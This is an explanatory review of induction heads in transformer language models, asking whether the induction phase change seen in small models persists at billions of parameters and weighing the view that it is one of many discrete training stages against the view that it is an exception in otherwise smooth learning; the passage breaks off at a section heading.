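# Does the induction-head phase change persist in multi-billion-parameter language models?

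## Induction heads and the early jump in the use of context

An induction head is a part of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and making the word that followed it more likely to be predicted. Transformers with two or more layers form these heads during a fairly short window early in training. In the same window, the models become much better at using text from far back in the context, and a bump appears in their training error curve. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) called this event a "phase change" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The term "induction transition" is more neutral because it leaves open what kind of change it is.

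A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a drop of 0.4 nats means that the probability has grown by a factor of about 1.5. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and compare them to work out the order in which a model learned things. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely they can determine that order.

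A transformer has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. A layer normally contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on each position separately. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to and including it. It gives each of these positions a weight based on how well its key matches the query, with the weights summing to one. The head then adds up "values" from these positions in proportion to their weights and writes the result at the current position. Separate parameters determine where a head attends and what information it moves, and induction depends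 on that separation.

### The circuit, step by step

Suppose a text has token A at position 5, token B at position 6, and A again at position 40. Two attention heads in different layers together predict B for position 41.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6, it reads A from position 5 and writes it into the residual stream. The residual stream at position 6 then encodes both the token B and the fact that A came just before it, in different directions of the same vector.

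In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 40 from the token A. It forms its keys from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 6 encodes A, although the token there is B. The query matches this key, so the head attends to position 6, one step past the earlier A. After this matching step, the head copies B using the value at position 6, which carries B. Its output at position 40 raises the logit of B, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

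Elhage and colleagues identify shifting the keys by one token as the central trick. In the small two-layer model they analyzed, this was also the only significant way the model used its two layers together. One previous-token head in the first layer fed several induction heads in the second. The rule works for any tokens A and B. The heads completed even repeated strings of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

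Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a test of this circuit in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the loss caused by deleting the head the replacement recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule that attends to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook circuit therefore covers most of what an induction head does in a small model, though the rest looks fuzzier. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous A and the induction head attends one position after it.

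### Why one layer is not enough

All the heads in a layer run in parallel, so none of them can use another's output. In a one-layer model, position 6 holds B but no information about the token before it, A. An attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions, so a head at position 40 cannot favor position 6 for coming after A.

Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models instead learn a large table of "skip-trigrams", rules by which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the current one. For example, an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". The training data fixes the table, and the rules are rather crude. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". Some of the rules copy earlier tokens into places where they seem plausible, which is a weak form of learning from context, but they do not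 depend on how those tokens were used earlier in the text.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, vectors of width *m* and *p* bits of numerical precision can solve the task on every sequence of length *n* only if the product *hmp* grows at least in proportion to *n*. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant width and precision that grows only as the logarithm of *n*. The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds a string of *k* bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. They interleave her bits with markers that he controls, so that the correct induction answer is the bit he wants. Because a one-layer head only takes a weighted average over positions, Alice can compress her share of that average into a message whose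 length is proportional to *hmp*. No message shorter than *k* bits can work in general, which gives the bound.

This statement is about growth and leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not by itself rule out induction in a wide one-layer model with a context of a few thousand tokens. The better evidence for such models is that Olsson and colleagues trained them and no induction heads appeared.

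### Two scores

To follow induction heads through training one needs a number for each head at each checkpoint. The usual choice is the prefix-matching score, which Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, state cleanly. Draw *n* random tokens, write the sequence out twice, and average the attention that the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

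$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1)$$

Here α(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*. The current token first occurred at *i* − *n*, so the score measures attention to the next position, *i* − *n* + 1. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1. With the 50-token sequences that Aoyama and colleagues use, a head that spread its attention evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02.

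The prefix-matching score measures matching but not copying, and Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a 2025 paper on models that learn with less literal copying, examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinarily trained comparison model and found that two of them made the correct token less likely.

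The other number describes the whole model. The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token of a context minus the average loss at the 500th:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

With the terms in this order, a larger positive number means that the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. (The original paper uses both orders, so −0.4 on some of its graphs is the same result as 0.4.) Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. The score measures how much earlier text of any kind helps the model predict later text. It does not isolate the narrower ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is often what "in-context learning" means.

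### Four changes in one window

The clearest observations come from twelve small models with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half with attention only. Each had 12 heads per layer and was trained on about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each model, one every 50 million tokens, which is often enough to see how a change unfolds. In every model with more than one layer, four things happened together.

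The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there for the rest of training. Before the change, the loss largely stopped improving beyond about the 50th token of a context, but after the change it kept falling past that point.

Prefix-matching scores had been low for every head, then rose sharply for a few of them. Aoyama and colleagues later saw much the same in a 125-million-parameter model of their own. The matching score, the best head's direct contribution to the right answer, and the right answer's rank among all tokens changed abruptly at about the same time, and the share of exactly correct completions followed slightly later.

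The training loss showed a bump. A loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, but this one briefly steepened again before flattening out. Olsson and colleagues found no other place in training where that happened. The loss averages over many kinds of predictions, and learning a skill such as arithmetic would hardly change it, so a change visible in the loss must affect a great many tokens.

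For the fourth sign, Olsson and colleagues recorded the model's loss at each checkpoint on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. Each list of 10,000 losses is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and the points form a path over the course of training. The researchers used principal component analysis to project these paths onto the two directions of greatest variation, and the paths turned sharply in the same window. One-layer models showed none of the four changes.

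These four measurements are not independent. The in-context learning score, the loss curve and the path of per-token losses all summarize how well the model predicts tokens, and only the prefix-matching scores come from inside the network. But the details of the predictions do point to induction. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, most of the tokens whose probability changed during the window were repetitions. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which had occurred before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs". A copying mechanism would produce that error, but a general improvement in language skill would not.

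The change is abrupt compared with the flat stretches on either side, but the data can be explained without a literal discontinuity. Olsson and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their general account and at about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. If the change filled that second range, it would take up a fifth of a 10-billion-token run and span about forty checkpoints.

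The range also overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The warm-up is probably not the cause, since the one-layer models were trained in the same way and had no bump. A second set of small models, trained only on books, also went through the transition. However, each model was trained only once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

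### Moving the jump and removing the heads

The fact that induction heads form in the same window as the jump in the use of context does not prove that they cause it. The alternative that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is that a model first learns to combine its layers during this window. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and the others might cause the rest of the jump.

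Their "smeared-key" experiment bears directly on this. If induction needs two layers only because the key must contain the preceding token, then one can build that in. In the altered architecture each head mixes every key with the key before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the weight *a*, and the function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A head can now do the shift without a previous-token head. If induction drives the jump, one-layer models should show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction is only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time.

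The one-layer smeared-key model went through the transition, which the ordinary one-layer model never did, and the two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its control. The one-layer result seems the hardest in the paper to reconcile with rival explanations, because a model with a single attention layer cannot have jumped by learning to combine attention layers. Induction is therefore enough to produce a jump of this kind, but other mechanisms may still form alongside it in an ordinary deep model. Olsson and colleagues present the altered models only at one and two layers, and they rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models.

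Later work is consistent with this. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a similar change to keys and values. With this change, a one-layer model learned induction much faster than a standard two-layer model with twice the parameters. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a very small transformer on an artificial task to 19 quantities. Three of them make up an induction head, and their growth drives the fall in the loss. When training could change only those three, the head still emerged, and did so slightly sooner.

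The other intervention was ablation, which removes one head at a time from a trained model. Olsson and colleagues ran each model once and stored all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern held at its stored value. Freezing the patterns prevents the ablation from changing where later heads attend, so the test isolates what the removed head itself contributes to the prediction. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score, because the score is a difference and a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more left to gain from context.

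For small models with MLPs, the same test is only suggestive, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, because an MLP can depend on several heads at once, so the effects of removing them no longer simply add up. Redundancy between heads can also make the test misleading. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images of handwritten characters from examples in its context. Deleting its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the model still reached 98% when that head was the only one left on in its layer. Removing heads one by one can therefore hide what they do. This error would understate the role of induction heads, so it does not undermine the attention-only result.

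### The question at larger sizes

In small models, the evidence that induction heads produce the jump is strong, and for attention-only models it is causal. Olsson and colleagues also reported the transition in models of up to 13 billion parameters, with a final score of about 0.4 nats at every size, but this evidence comes from far fewer checkpoints and includes no ablations. The remaining questions are whether the jump persists in models with billions of parameters and, if so, what kind of event it is. One reading is that it is the largest of many discrete stages, short periods of rapid change that separate longer, quieter stretches of training. Another is that it is a single abrupt event in otherwise smooth learning. A third is that it is an ordinary S-shaped learning curve, with a plateau, a rapid change and a second plateau, which smooth dynamics can produce without any phase transition.

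## The case that it is the largest of many discrete stages

Most people who see the induction transition as one stage among many work on developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a trained network by studying how its parts formed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) uses the induction transition as one of its two main examples. Its working hypothesis is that enough of what a network knows, though not necessarily all of it, arrives suddenly for transitions to be a sensible unit for describing training, much as embryologists describe an animal through the key steps of its development.

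If that is right, one could explain a large network one transition at a time rather than all at once. Safety is another reason to look for transitions. In the comments on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to see where it is heading, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. This is a good reason to look for transitions, but it isn't evidence that there are many.

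### Why the others might have gone unnoticed

Timaeus, an AI safety organization that pursues this program, acknowledged in its 2023 launch announcement that the strongest criticism it knew of was that transitions exist in neural network training, but nobody yet knew how common they were. A reader commenting on the announcement had the opposite worry, that a detector of transitions might go off all the time. Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who established the research agenda, replied with the main argument for this reading.

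Murfet thought it too early to say how many transitions occur in the training of a large language model. If there are many, he expected them to range from changes in how the whole network computes to changes in some small part of it. Researchers would find the large ones first because they are easier to see, and the onset of in-context learning is about as large as a change can get. Finding small transitions would require finer tools, just as physicists need higher energies to probe shorter distances.

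He offered one example from each end. At the large end he cited the results of Olsson and colleagues, which he found convincing. At the small end he cited toy models of superposition, tiny artificial networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. These networks go through a transition when they start packing features together, and he thought larger models probably do too. The first example is solid, at least for small language models, but the second is extrapolated from networks that do not process language, and he gave no examples between the two.

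The loss curve averages over many kinds of prediction, so small transitions are hard to see in it. As Murfet noted in another discussion, a circuit that serves one subtask among thousands can appear abruptly and barely change the average. If a new circuit lowers the loss by a full nat on one token in ten thousand, the average loss falls by 0.0001 nats, which is too small to see in a noisy curve. By comparison, the induction transition raised the small models' in-context learning score by roughly a quarter of a nat.

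A single visible bump is therefore weak evidence against there being many transitions, and no evidence for them. If the missing transitions can always be called too small to see, the view could become impossible to refute. Murfet described a situation that would damage the program, in which the spectrum has a large "gap" below the few big, obvious transitions, and all the ones that matter for alignment are so small that studying them takes a great deal of compute or very sophisticated ideas. Small transitions would still exist, but they would be of little practical use. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists a worse possibility among the ways the program could fail, in which induction heads form in a transition and almost everything else develops gradually.

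### Five stages in a model of three million parameters

The best evidence for stages that don't show in the loss curve comes from a very small language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose this architecture to compare their results with those of Olsson and colleagues. They first divided the training run into stages using a measure that makes no reference to language, and then examined what the model had learned in each, rather than picking a skill and tracking its development.

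That measure is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the possible small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. In simple cases, each direction in which the loss rises with the square of the change adds one half to the coefficient, each direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds a quarter, and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The coefficient therefore roughly measures how complex the model is at that point in training.

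Researchers have to estimate it for real networks. At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues started a random walk from the saved weights, with one force pulling the weights toward lower loss and another keeping them near their starting values. The estimate was higher when the average loss during the walk was further above the starting loss.

The reason to expect stages in this number comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible settings of the weights at once. After seeing *n* samples, this learner favors the region of weights with the lowest value of, approximately,

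$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is the loss in that region and λ its local learning coefficient. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a coefficient that is higher by 10. The simpler region wins until the learner has seen about 9,100 samples. After that the first term outweighs the second, and the learner's preference switches to the more complex region. Ordinary training moves a single set of weights by small steps, so Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. Whether such a switch would make the induction transition a phase transition in the strict sense is a separate dispute.

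The stage boundaries are the points where the smoothed curve of the coefficient levels off, meaning that its slope against the logarithm of training time is zero or has a minimum very close to zero. Each stage is the stretch of rising or falling complexity between two boundaries. This method gave five stages over about 50,000 training steps.

| Stage | Steps | What the model acquired | Evidence |
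|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one | Predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for a bigram predictor |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens | Loss on these sequences improved greatly relative to other text, and erasing information about position began to hurt |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attended more and more to the preceding token |
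| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads, and the loss at the 500th token of a context fell further below the loss at the 50th |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Unexplained | The researchers found no significant change |

The event that Olsson and colleagues described as a single change spans two of these stages, which together cover 10,500 steps, about a fifth of the run. The split makes sense mechanistically because induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

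The two halves overlap, however. Some first-layer heads had begun to attend to the preceding token in stage 2, and the previous-token scores kept rising through stage 4. The heads that would later make up the circuit also began to read from and write to shared parts of the residual stream in stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any measurable sign of induction. The circuit therefore does not form all at once, even if its effect on the predictions comes fairly suddenly.

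The division into stages is not arbitrary, for two reasons. The scores for bigrams, longer sequences and attention heads change roughly where the coefficient's boundaries fall, even though the coefficient is computed without them. Hoogland and colleagues also trained the model with five seeds, each giving different starting weights and a different ordering of the data, and the first four stages appeared every time. The fifth stage split further in three of the five runs, but the estimates are noisy that late in training and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

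The result does not establish that the transitions between stages are abrupt. The coefficient fell during stage 3 and rose in the stages on either side, so two of the boundaries are simply the points where it changed direction. Any smooth curve that goes up, down and up again has two such points. The number and location of the boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether one uses training time or its logarithm, and how flat a stretch must be to count as a pause. Hoogland and colleagues list all four choices. If stages are discrete in a demanding sense, the change from one to the next should be fast compared with what surrounds it, and a pause in one summary number cannot show that.

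Stage 3 also fits the theory poorly. The singular learning account of a transition, like the older theory of how simple linear networks learn, describes steps toward greater complexity, but here the model became simpler by this measure just as it was building the first half of the induction circuit. The researchers do not know why. The theory also defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimates are stable anyway, for reasons not yet understood.

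### Similar progressions in other small models

The same group ran the analysis on a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. It also went through five stages. The model first learned the best guess that ignores the examples, and then learned to use them. In the next two stages, many of the weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. These later stages seem more like refinements of existing skills than new ones, so a stage need not correspond to a new ability. The number of stages found also depends on the measure used, since standard measures of the curvature of the loss detected only one of the four boundaries between stages.

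An artificial task shows the progression toward induction more cleanly. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a different chain, so the model had to infer the chain's rules from the context. The model first gave all symbols the same probability, then predicted each symbol by how often it had occurred so far in the sequence (unigram prediction), and finally by how often it had followed the current symbol (bigram prediction). The switch to this last strategy, a statistical version of induction, was rapid.

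This is probably the clearest case of a sequence of stages ending in something like an induction head. But the task allows only a handful of strategies, each much better than the one before. Ordinary text contains thousands of patterns that vary in usefulness, and a model can learn them at different times. Stages that are distinct in the artificial task could easily overlap when a model trains on ordinary text.

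Murfet's expectation that finer tools will turn up smaller things also has some support. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same 3-million-parameter model with a method that works on individual tokens. For each of the model's 16 attention heads, they estimated how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of a given token, compared with the effect on the overall loss. This gave them 16 numbers per token, which they used to draw a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

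As the induction circuit formed, the tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved apart from the rest, and spaces, line breaks and similar tokens split off into their own group. Wang and colleagues connect that group to a structure for counting such tokens. Earlier studies missed this important structure, even though the model is small and well studied. The maps for three other seeds look much the same.

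A hidden structure need not have formed in an abrupt transition, though. Some of the spacing tokens left the main group somewhere between steps 900 and 9,000, a period of about a sixth of the run. Wang and colleagues describe the changes in this period as rapid, but a structure that took several thousand steps to form could have grown smoothly.

### The same order in models of up to 12 billion parameters

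None of these models has close to a billion parameters. The broadest evidence for larger sizes comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints, including those of Pythia, a family of openly available transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also used GPT-2 models of two sizes and trained 18 small models, six each with the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV are not transformers. They carry information forward in a running internal state and have no attention heads of the kind that perform induction in a transformer.

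The researchers took about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that do not occur in the training data. For each word, they compared the probability that a checkpoint assigned to it with its *n*-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the preceding *n* − 1 words in the training data. With *n* = 1 this is the word's overall frequency, and with *n* = 5 it depends on the four preceding words.

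Every model's predictions first came to resemble single-word frequencies, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones worsened, and it worsened more in larger models.

In a second analysis, Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. They describe three phases, in which the weight on word frequency first rises, then falls while the weight on 5-grams climbs, and finally both begin to settle. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three predictors together explained 86 to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. They still explained at least half even in the largest models at the end of training.

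This matches the first two stages of the 3-million-parameter model, bigrams and then longer sequences, in a model 4,000 times as large, which gives some support to the idea of a universal sequence of stages. The order also holds for Mamba and RWKV, so it cannot depend on attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that it may come from the next-word prediction task itself. However, they tested those two architectures only in models of 130 and 169 million parameters that had seen about 2 billion tokens.

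But this order does not establish discrete stages. The peaks are broad and overlap, with each kind of prediction fading as the next grows, and Michaelov and colleagues fit no boundaries between them. A learner without discrete stages should show the same order, because evidence about short sequences builds up faster. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens has 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion possible triples, so a typical pair appears far more often than a typical triple.

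Broad peaks are also compatible with abrupt learning. An average over 78,000 words would look smooth even if the model learned each sequence in a sudden step, as long as the steps came at different times. The data are too coarse to distinguish gradual from abrupt learning, and are mainly useful for showing that the order carries over to large models.

The study also has no predictor that measures whether a word repeats something from earlier in the same text, so it cannot locate the induction transition among the phases or compare its size with anything else. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads that copy from the context appear only after a model has learned *n*-grams from its training data. That fits the order in the small model, although they add that the exact relation between the two is unknown.

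### What the view predicts for large models

If the induction transition is the largest of many stages, it should persist in models with billions of parameters and remain the easiest to see. These models should learn bigrams and common longer sequences before the transition. Across closely spaced checkpoints, previous-token heads should strengthen before induction heads, perhaps with a pause in between as in the small model.

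The more distinctive prediction is that smaller transitions occur before and after the induction window, in much the same order from one seed to the next. Most should be invisible in the overall loss but show up in at least two independent measures. Some may matter a great deal to users. When a reader suggested that the big transitions plausibly correspond to important gains in capability, Murfet agreed. Finding any abrupt change in a billion-parameter model after the induction window would support this view.

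Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than in toy networks, with only brief pauses between them. They also expect only large-scale changes, such as the onset of in-context learning, to affect the whole network's local learning coefficient enough to appear as separate stages. A billion-parameter model might therefore show few stage boundaries by that measure even if it has many small transitions, and finding those transitions would require examining parts of the network separately.

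The computing time required would not make such a test impossible. The full set of estimates for the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, and the time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 200,000 hours. A lighter version of the procedure took only about 2 hours per run on one of Google's TPU chips, which would scale to about 2,000 hours. The view would be seriously weakened if such measurements, taken on closely spaced checkpoints and separate parts of a large model, showed a sharp change in the induction window and only slow drift before and after it.

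## The case that it is an exception in otherwise smooth learning

The average loss can hide small transitions, but it also fits a simpler explanation of the induction transition. Copying from the context improves prediction almost everywhere in text, so learning to copy puts a visible bend in the average loss. On this explanation, everything else a model learns is either gradual or too narrow to show in the average, so the rest of the curve declines smoothly.

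Hardly anyone defends this view outright. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, describe it as the usual attitude, with sudden changes "treated as isolated curiosities", but they reject it. Olsson and colleagues come closest to it because they found no other bump in the loss curve, though that curve shows only the average loss. Most of the support for this view comes from researchers who were studying something else, and some of them favor the opposite conclusion.

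### The arithmetic of averaging

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, put the averaging argument in a form one can calculate with. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls smoothly while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. They suppose that prediction breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. The model learns the most frequently used skills first. The share of predictions that depend on skill *k* is

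$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall off, and the denominator makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the prediction from *b* to *a*. After *n* skills the average loss is approximately

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

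The second term is the reducible loss, which further learning could remove. Learning skill *n* lowers the average loss by (*b* − *a*)*p*ₙ, or about α/*n* of the remaining reducible loss.

If α = 0.3, skill 1 removes about a quarter of the reducible loss (the approximation gives 30%, but it is rough for the first few skills). Skill 10 removes about 3%, and skill 1,000 about 0.03%. The drop from skill 1 would be visible on any loss curve, while the drop from skill 1,000 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

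The later skills also crowd together in time. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often it comes up. On that assumption, a model that has learned 1,000 skills will learn about 700 more by the time it has trained for twice as long. Each new skill lowers the loss only slightly, and the drops are so close together that the curve would look smooth even without noise.

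Real text seems to have an even flatter distribution. The loss of the Pythia models falls with model size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. With that value, learning skill 1 would remove only about 8% of the reducible loss, and learning skill 1,000 would remove less than 0.01%.

### Why copying would stand out

Copying is useful wherever a name, phrase or piece of formatting comes up again. When Michaud and colleagues tried to sort a small model's predictions by skill, they first removed the ones that induction could solve, partly because there were so many. They dropped every token that completed a three-token sequence already in the context.

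A common skill doesn't necessarily produce a bump, however. In the quantization model, the network learns the most useful skill first and each later skill reduces the loss by less, so the loss falls steeply and then flattens out. The curve steepens again only if a skill is both common and learned late. Induction is learned late because it depends on previous-token heads. The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might be more realistic.

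Few other skills are likely to be both common and hard to learn. Knowing which word usually follows another is common but easy, and long addition is hard but rare. This seems to be the best argument for treating the induction transition as an exception, although it rests on plausibility rather than on measurements of different skills.

The argument also implies that the bump should persist in large models. How often text repeats itself doesn't depend on the model, and a larger model trained on the same text mostly gains rarer skills, so averaging gives no reason to expect the bump to shrink.

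In early experiments, however, Michaud and colleagues had trouble grouping the predictions that induction could solve. Their method groups two predictions when improving them would change the weights in similar ways, so one might expect it to group these easily if copying were a single skill. The method is crude and they applied it to a model with only 19 million parameters, so this is at most a hint that copying is several skills rather than one.

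### What a smooth average can hide

The averaging argument works whether or not the small steps exist. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which they do. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Some subtasks come up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

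The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. If skills are discrete, predicting each of these gradually improving tokens must depend on several skills. But a learner with no discrete skills would produce the same gradual curves, and the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one model of each size.

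Michaud and colleagues also checked whether the groups of predictions they found had the sizes their theory implies. The sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against an expected −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2. But this tests how often a language model uses its skills, not whether it learns them suddenly. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth process may be the simpler account.

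Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for the hidden steps more directly. They trained a 9-million-parameter transformer on three-digit addition and a 40-million-parameter one on Wikipedia. At closely spaced checkpoints, they split the change in each token's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, choosing directions where the loss has high curvature. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed similarly along the same direction.

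In the addition task, this method found a group in which 97% of the examples involved carrying a digit. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves never produced a group with much more than half. On Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that share a grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups showed sudden changes along one direction while the tokens' ordinary loss fell smoothly.

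This is evidence that a smooth curve can hide organized learning, but it is weaker evidence that the learning is abrupt. The formula that dates a breakthrough picks the point where a curve's slope changes most, and every curve, however gentle, has such a point. Changes along other directions can also cancel out a sharp change along one, so that the model's actual prediction improves gradually. When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the Wikipedia tokens by ordinary loss, breakthroughs appeared only very early in training, as we would expect if the phase change is an exception.

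*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) has an example that relates more directly to what a model can do. In a modified version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, predictions based on short stretches of text improved in a series of clear steps while the overall validation loss declined smoothly. So a smooth loss curve can hide such steps in at least some language models, but we don't yet know how much of the learning in a model with billions of parameters happens this way.

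### Loss curves that share one shape

There is better evidence that the average loss falls smoothly. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the Celerity models, which have 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When they divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided, which they call collapse.

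The curves collapse only if models of different sizes share the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same time over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. Meta's Llama-2 curves do not collapse, which Bergsma and colleagues attribute to mismatched settings rather than sudden learning.

The comparison is sensitive enough to expose problems that a single loss curve can hide. In one 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault began to distort the loss at about 60% of training. The distortion was clear when the curve was compared with a smaller model's, but the run's own smoothed loss curve showed no problem until after 90%. The comparison would probably also have exposed a second bump as broad as the induction transition, if one had occurred late in one of these runs at a point that varied with model size. This is good evidence that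 the rest of learning is smooth, at least in terms of average loss.

The evidence is much weaker early in training. Olsson and colleagues reported that the induction transition came between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their models, although different training settings could shift it. Suppose the same range held for the Celerity models, which train on 20 tokens per parameter. The transition would then fall between about 40% and 80% of the way through training for the smallest model, which sees 6 billion tokens, and between about 3% and 6% for the largest, which sees 78 billion. A prominent bump at such different places should spoil the match.

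Bergsma and colleagues report only small early deviations at this ratio, which they attribute to learning-rate warm-up taking up a larger share of the shorter runs. The transition may have come earlier than this in the small models, or be hard to see against the general fall in the loss. Averaging each curve over 100 steps would blur a narrow bump further.

They also fitted a smooth formula to the curves of 111-million-parameter models and used it to predict the curves of much larger ones. The predictions were close, but the reported error excludes the first 20% of training, when the curves are noisy. In a 3.3-billion-parameter run with 30 tokens per parameter, a transition that ended at 5 billion tokens would end about 5% of the way through training, within the excluded period. The formula may therefore predict nearly all of training accurately and still miss the transition.

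### Jumps that come from the scoring

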